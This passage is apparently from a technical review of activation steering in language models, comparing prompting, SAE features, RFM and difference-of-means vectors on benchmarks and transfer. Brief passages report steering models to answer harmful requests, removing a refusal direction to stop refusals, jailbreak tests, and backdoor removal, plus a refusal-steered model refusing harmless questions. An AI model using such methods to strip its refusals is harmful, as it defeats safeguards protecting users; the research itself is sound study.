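score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, steered Gemma toward alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and advised drinking responsibly, which earned ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. When they steered it toward China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. That answer got a concept rating of 2 but scored 0 because it ignored the question.

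The table gives the average AxBench scores for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting easily performed best. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling the model to work the concept into its answer. Jørgensen and Hansen think this baseline can seem unfair because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This training advantage doesn't matter to a user who only wants the result, except where the model would refuse the request, as in the jailbreak test that Hsu and colleagues ran.

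The difference of means steered clearly better than the SAE features at layer 20 but only slightly better at layer 31. It was also among the best methods at detecting concepts in text, where the SAEs were again not competitive.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed the poor scores partly on the choice of features. Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it, but these may not show what amplifying it does. One feature in a Gemma model responded to the word "primary", but steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a hair feature from a later layer produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

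Their output score measures this effect. For each feature, they use the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores to list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. They run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and measure how much more probable the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes. This takes one run of the model per feature and no labels. Features with high output scores were mostly in the later layers.

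Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement and call SAEs competitive with supervised methods.

Much of the improvement appeared even without the filter. In the team's own rerun of the test, unfiltered SAE features scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, up from 0.191 and 0.140 in the original results. The team suggests that different test instructions or an unstable judge could explain the difference. Compared with this rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The team took the other methods' scores from the original paper, so it is unclear whether the score for difference of means would also have risen in a rerun. Prompting was more stable, at least when another team reran it. *Towards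 Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a score of 1.079 on the same model, almost identical to the original.

Filtering also removes concepts from the average. If 30 of 100 features score 0.55 and the other 70 score 0.18, the average is 0.29. Dropping the 70 weak features raises the average to 0.55 but doesn't improve any vector, so it doesn't help a user who wants one of those 70 concepts.

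*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by plotting the average score against the share of concepts kept. It tests a filter in which a language model judges each feature from descriptions of the texts that activate it and its effect on the output. On 500 concepts at one layer of the smaller Gemma model, the area under the curve was 30.5% larger with this filter than with Arad and colleagues' filter, and 23.2% larger than with no filter. These figures imply that Arad and colleagues' filter did about 6% worse than no filter. This suggests that the benefit of their filter may not carry over to other models, but it doesn't refute their AxBench result, which used a different model.

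A control experiment in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that filtering randomly chosen steering vectors can be enough to beat the difference of means. The paper's method trains a small SAE on a collection of steering vectors instead of activations, then interprets and filters the 16 directions it finds. The control replaced these directions with 16 vectors drawn at random from the collection. The random vectors that survived the filter beat the difference of means in five of the seven combinations of model and layer where any survived. The SAE still helped, since it beat random selection in six of the seven, and 36 of its vectors survived, compared with 13 random ones. But a method that can discard its failures has an advantage over one that must produce a vector for every concept, as the RFM must on the 512-concept benchmark.

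### Choosing features with labels

A researcher who has labelled prompts can use them to search an SAE's dictionary. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. One gives each feature i the score

sᵢ = |mᵢ − m′ᵢ| / (Vᵢ + V′ᵢ)

where mᵢ and Vᵢ are the mean and variance of the feature's activity on prompts with the concept, and m′ᵢ and V′ᵢ are the same quantities on prompts without it. The features with the highest scores then determine the steering vector. The other method subtracts the two sets of means and keeps only the largest positive and negative differences, which amounts to a difference of means with the small components deleted. Both need the same kind of labels as an RFM, so the SAE no longer saves any labelling. Its contribution is to limit the search to directions in its dictionary.

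Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted a tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They matched features to tags by an F1 score adjusted for how common each tag was, dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at layers 17 and 32.

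On several forums, the chosen features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Random features with their public descriptions scored about the same as in AxBench, so an easier evaluation is less likely to explain the result here than in Arad and colleagues' study. The comparison with LoRA is still uneven because nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange concepts. Prompting scored higher on these concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because simple tags such as "baseball" are easier for a model to understand, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

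Keeping the 50 best matches also favours concepts that the SAE represents well. The pipeline's results therefore show that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE has a good feature for every concept a user might name. The output score added little to these results, which is further evidence that the score's usefulness depends on the setting.

The pipeline failed on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model, and Jørgensen and Hansen don't know how to make it work. Much of the evidence for the RFM comes from Llama-3.1-8B, so RFM vectors currently have the stronger record on that model.

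*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs also steer better, using 90 SAEs trained on three language models. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, it found some correlation, strongest for a type of SAE that keeps very few features active at a time. In their own experiments, Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference between SAEs with few and many active features.

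### Newer methods on AxBench's scoring

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) optimises sparse features instead of selecting them. It uses gradient ascent to steer a model's text toward one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. Under AxBench's scoring, it did best on five of the six levels. On "understand" it scored 0.950, compared with 0.752 for difference-of-means steering and 0.907 for a dense version of the method. The small gap between the sparse and dense versions suggests that most of the gain over difference-of-means steering comes from the optimisation rather than the sparse features.

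*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports higher AxBench scores than prompting and several kinds of LoRA at layer 20 of both Gemma models. Its steering method is designed to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations. On the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. The method uses neither an SAE nor an RFM, but its scores show that steering does not have to trail prompting by the large gap AxBench found.

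### What the difference of means can connect

The RFM's inventors and their co-authors did not include an SAE in their steering trials. Winninger leaves the comparison to future work and says it is unclear how the subspace an RFM finds relates to SAE features. The obvious way to compare them indirectly is through the difference of means, which researchers have tested against both RFMs and SAEs.

In AxBench, it steered better than SAE features chosen by their descriptions. Its results against the RFM ranged from about equal in Hsu and colleagues' tests at a fixed strength to far worse in the JavaScript trial on Llama. So if a concept has good labelled prompts, an RFM vector will probably steer at least as well as an SAE feature chosen by its description.

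The size of the gap between an RFM and an SAE can't be inferred this way. LoRA and the difference of means also appear in both sets of tests, but the gap between them differs. In AxBench, LoRA scored nearly twice as high as the difference of means at layer 20 and almost four times as high at layer 31. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, LoRA trained on ten example answers was only about two percentage points ahead of the difference of means at a fixed strength. The tests differ in their tasks, training data and number of steered layers, and any of these could also change the gap between an RFM and an SAE.

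An indirect comparison through the difference of means also can't reliably rank RFM vectors against SAE features chosen by output score or by labels. Those features beat AxBench's published score for the difference of means, but no one has tested both under the same conditions. For detection, even this indirect comparison can't be made, because the RFM tests did not include the difference of means.

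AxBench's datasets are public, so an outside team could add an RFM, train it on the same texts as the other methods, and choose its steering strength by the same rule. The SAE should get the same labels for choosing its features, and its average should include concepts for which it has no good feature. The team would also need concepts from other sources, because AxBench's come from an SAE's own dictionary and can't be used to measure how often an SAE lacks the concept a user wants.

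## Transfer across prompts, languages, layers and models

A concept vector comes from one set of prompts, usually in one language, at one layer of one model. If the vector captures the concept and not just those prompts, it should work on new prompts and in other languages. It might also work at other layers, or in other models after some conversion. Researchers have tested most of these transfers, but mainly with difference-of-means vectors. The evidence on RFM vectors comes almost entirely from the method's inventors and covers only transfer to other languages, side effects on other tasks, and the partial transfer test for hallucination detectors.

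### From one prompt to another

A steering vector can strengthen a behaviour on average and still weaken it on many individual prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that the effect of steering varied widely between prompts for every behaviour it tested, and was negative for some prompts.

Joschka Braun investigated why steering is unreliable in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. He used 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each from 250 pairs of activations in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. He then tested on 500 other questions per dataset whether steering moved the model's scores toward the answer that shows the behaviour. Steering moved the scores the wrong way on about a third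 of the questions, ranging from 3% for the best dataset to 50% for the worst.

Two measurements on the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. One, mentioned earlier, is how far the differences between pairs agree in direction. Braun divides their average length by the length of their average:

M = (mean of ‖δᵢ‖) / ‖mean of δᵢ‖

M is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and it grows as they cancel out. If they all have the same length, M is one divided by their average cosine with the steering vector. M was near 2 (an average cosine of about 0.5) for the datasets where steering worked best, and above 4 (an average cosine below 0.25) for those where it worked worst.

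The other measurement is how well the two classes separate along the difference of means:

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((V₁ + V₀)/2)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average projections of the two classes and V₁ and V₀ are their variances. In the earlier example with correlated noise, d′ is 2 along the difference of means and 3.3 along the probe's direction. Datasets with a higher d′ along the difference of means steered better.

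Logistic regression and a related classifier separated the two classes almost completely, even on datasets where steering worked badly, but Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations he used to train the classifiers. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can separate 1,000 points whatever their labels, so we can learn little about the datasets from this result. An RFM could fit its training prompts equally well, so a good fit is not evidence that the concept is steerable.

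Braun also tried seven prompt formats, which varied in whether the prompt included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors from the same dataset but different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but their average effects were similar, and datasets that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard with the others. He concludes that reliability depends mostly on how the model represents a behaviour and only a little on the wording of the prompts. The study covers a single model, and its evidence is correlational. He also tested all the vectors with the same format, which may have favoured those whose training prompts looked like it.

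The format matters much less when the activations are averaged over a long text. *From Stories to Features* compared five ways of presenting the same stories to Qwen3-8B, and the resulting vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Braun instead read a single token, either the answer or the token just before it, depending on the format.

The number of texts also matters, and it affects the direction more than detection. With eight stories containing the concept and eight without it, a difference-of-means vector already ranked a story with the concept above one without it 81–93% of the time. But two vectors computed from separate sets of this size had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories in each group, the similarity rose to at least 0.91. Researchers who tune an RFM by its detection accuracy could check whether the direction is stable by splitting the prompts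 in half and comparing the two resulting vectors, but the RFM studies don't report this test.

These story vectors also steered chat models. The team wrote neutral questions for 1,035 pairs of opposite concepts and scored the answers from 0 to 2 with a formula adapted from AxBench. With one layer and one strength for all the concepts, the average score ranged from 1.18 to 1.27 across the three models. Choosing the best layer and strength of those tried inflates these averages, but only slightly, because all the pairs shared one setting.

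### From one task to another

Steering a model toward one behaviour can make it worse at others. Hsu and colleagues measured this with RFM vectors, both at a fixed strength and with CLAS. They steered models toward step-by-step reasoning, refusing toxic requests or answering harmful ones, then tested them on all 11 of their tasks. This time each prompt asked for the behaviour that the task required, so the unsteered model usually did well. The table shows the change in Llama-3.1-70B's score, in percentage points, on four of the tasks.

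| Task measured | Toward reasoning, fixed | Toward reasoning, CLAS | Toward refusal, fixed | Toward refusal, CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex vocabulary | −21 | −13 | −17 | −72 |
| Turning reviews positive | −6 | 0 | −14 | −46 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | −46 | −6 | −6 | −88 |
| Translation | +6 | −10 | −61 | −85 |

CLAS did less damage than a fixed strength on three of these four tasks when the target was reasoning, but more damage on all four when the target was refusal. The unsteered model answered 92% of the exam questions correctly, so an 88-point fall leaves 4%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the steered model had probably stopped answering, perhaps because it refused harmless questions too.

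For refusal on this model, CLAS did not avoid the severe losses of the two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT, although Hsu and colleagues conclude that it does. LoRA lost 34 to 95 points on the four tasks, and ReFT lost 61 to 94. CLAS looked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it lost 27 points on vocabulary and 4 on translation when steering toward refusal.

The reasoning results also show that a steering strength may not transfer between prompts for the same task. When the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B not to reason step by step, fixed-strength steering raised its score on maths problems from 24% to 54%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model was already doing what the steering was meant to produce, and the same strength was too much, lowering the score from 88% to 58%.

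Some side effects were beneficial. Steering Llama-3.2-1B toward reasoning with CLAS raised its score for turning reviews positive from 31% to 90%. A model steered toward refusal may also decline to summarise sexual content, which lowers its score but may be what a developer wants.

RFM directions disturbed other tasks less than random ones did when the target was reasoning, but results for the other two targets varied between models. The team did not report the same measurements for difference-of-means or logistic vectors, so it is unknown whether RFM vectors disturb other tasks less than vectors from these simpler methods.

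### From English to other languages

In their 2026 *Science* paper, the RFM's inventors used vectors learned from English prompts to steer models in other languages, and report that the vectors transferred very well. This is the main evidence that RFM vectors work on kinds of text other than the one that produced them. The test differs from their translation trial, in which the vector represented the language itself.

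The models may represent concepts independently of language, or English may have a special role. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) tested the second possibility by steering models toward a topic while they wrote in a chosen language. Vectors computed from English text worked better than those from any other language, including the output language. With a fully shared concept space, the source language should have made little difference. The paper's explanation is that the models choose topic words in an English-like representation and translate them in later layers.

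English vectors could therefore work in Hindi or Chinese even if vectors from those languages did not work in English. Testing RFM vectors computed from Hindi prompts on English ones would help separate the two interpretations, but the inventors' claim is about vectors computed from English prompts.

*Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) optimised a steering vector for one language and applied it to others. The vector worked better when the model represented the new language similarly to the original one. It also worked best on test data that resembled its training data.

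*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) measures how well a vector that represents one language works for another. Averaged over 12 languages, steering with a language's own vector scored 65.9, the nearest other language's vector 63.6, a random vector 62.4 and the most distant language's vector 62.1. A closely related language's vector therefore kept about a third of the advantage over a random vector, and a distant language's vector kept none. Vectors transferred much better between tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B, vectors computed from a test of whether one sentence follows from another raised scores on maths word problems from 73.6 to 77.0, slightly above the 76.5 reached with vectors computed from the maths problems themselves.

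Detection appears to transfer between languages more easily than steering. *From Stories to Features* extracted difference-of-means vectors from stories in four languages and tested them on stories in a fifth. In the median case, the vector ranked a story with the concept above one without it at least 99.7% of the time. Two language models wrote all the stories from the same kind of template, so real text in a new language would be a harder test.

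### From one layer to another

Every study that extracts concept vectors with an RFM fits a separate vector at each layer. The AGOP is computed from the activations of a single layer, and activations change from one layer to the next. A concept may be absent from the early layers, and the surrounding noise also differs between layers.

Neighbouring layers share a coordinate system, because each layer adds its result to the activation it receives. A vector from layer 15 therefore has some meaning at layer 16, and the difference of means might change little between them. A probe's direction can change much more. In the example with correlated noise, suppose the class averages stay the same but the correlation is 0.8 at one layer and −0.8 at the next. The difference of means is (1, 0) at both layers, but the best probe's direction rotates 77 degrees, from (0.78, −0.62) to (0.78, 0.62). The direction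 from an RFM that behaves like a probe would rotate in the same way.

No RFM study appears to have tested a vector at a layer other than the one it came from. The nearest evidence is from Arditi and colleagues, who took one difference-of-means vector per model and removed it at every layer. This stopped many refusals, so the direction must have kept at least part of its role at other layers. This result doesn't show that the vector was the best choice at each layer, and removing a direction is a different operation from adding one.

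Reusing an RFM vector across layers has little practical benefit, because fitting a new one takes little compute. Testing whether one transfers would still be useful, because a single vector that worked at many layers would be better evidence of a stable representation than 32 vectors fitted separately.

### From one model to another

A concept vector from one model usually can't be added to another model's activations. The activations may differ in size, as in Llama-3.2-1B (2,048 numbers) and Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 numbers). Models of equal size also have unrelated coordinates if they were trained from different random starting points. If all of a model's activations were rotated and its weights adjusted to undo the rotation, its concept vectors would rotate too, but its behaviour would stay the same, apart from the effects of a few operations that treat each coordinate separately. Training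 doesn't favour any one of these rotated versions, so the same concept can end up in different directions in different models.

The remedy is to learn a map between the two spaces. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations of models A and B on the same text, the simplest choice is the matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

and the vector for model B is then Wv, scaled to suit B. Between two models with 4,096 coordinates each, W has almost 17 million entries, so fitting it well takes far more text than extracting one vector.

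*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (ACL 2025) examines whether models that each learn concepts from their own training data arrive at the same ones. It reports that simple linear transformations are enough to align concept vectors from different models, and that vectors converted from one model to another control the second model's behaviour. It also reports transfer from smaller models to larger ones.

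Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) learned maps between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. They used the maps to transfer vectors for two safety tasks, refusing harmful requests and removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). They report that the transferred vectors changed the second model's output predictably, and that a small model could help align a larger one. In a harder task, fine-tuning had tied useful knowledge to a backdoor, and the intervention had to remove the backdoor but keep the knowledge. They also trained autoencoders to map between a base model and its fine-tuned version, which let them switch between the two behaviours while the model ran.

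A third approach needs no paired activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) aligns the matrices that two models use to turn their final activations into token scores. If the models share a vocabulary, each token has a row in both matrices, so the rows already form pairs. Vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter model, in most cases with trends similar to those of the larger model's own vectors. The method depends on the two matrices having similar geometry, which is more likely within one family of models than between models from different developers.

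None of these studies used RFM vectors. Even a perfect map W from model A to model B causes a problem for a vector used both to steer and to detect, because steering requires multiplying the vector by W, while detection requires multiplying it by the inverse transpose of W. Suppose B represents everything as A does, except that it doubles the second coordinate. In the correlated example, the probe's vector in A is (0.78, −0.62). Steering along it in A corresponds to steering along (0.53, −0.85) in B, after scaling to length one. The direction that best detects the concept in B is (0.93, −0.37), because B's second coordinate has to count half as much. The converted steering vector would detect the concept correctly 66% of the time, compared with 95% for the best direction. The difference of means avoids this problem because W turns A's difference of means into B's.

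The steering strength also has to be converted between models. *From Stories to Features* expresses it as a fraction of the typical activation norm at the chosen layer, so a setting such as 0.25 means roughly the same in every model.

A researcher who has the labelled prompts for a concept can run them through the second model and extract a new vector there. This takes less work than fitting a map between the models and avoids the map's errors. Maps are useful mainly when the original prompts are unavailable or when many vectors must be transferred at once.

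### Whether RFM vectors transfer better or worse

No study has compared how RFM and difference-of-means vectors transfer under the same conditions, so the evidence on which transfers better is only indirect. In the hallucination test, the RFM did better than untuned logistic regression but did not consistently outperform the other methods.

In theory, a probe gains accuracy by correcting for the noise in its training data, but this correction can reduce accuracy when the noise changes. In the correlated example, if new prompts have the opposite correlation, the probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 72%, while the difference of means stays at 84%. If the noise stays the same, the probe keeps its advantage. To the extent that an RFM behaves like a probe, its vectors carry the same risk when the noise changes.

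Real activations probably lie somewhere between these two cases, and where they lie may vary by concept. A team could test this by extracting RFM, logistic and difference-of-means vectors from the same English prompts, choosing each vector's steering strength on English questions only, and comparing how much of its effect each vector loses in several other languages.
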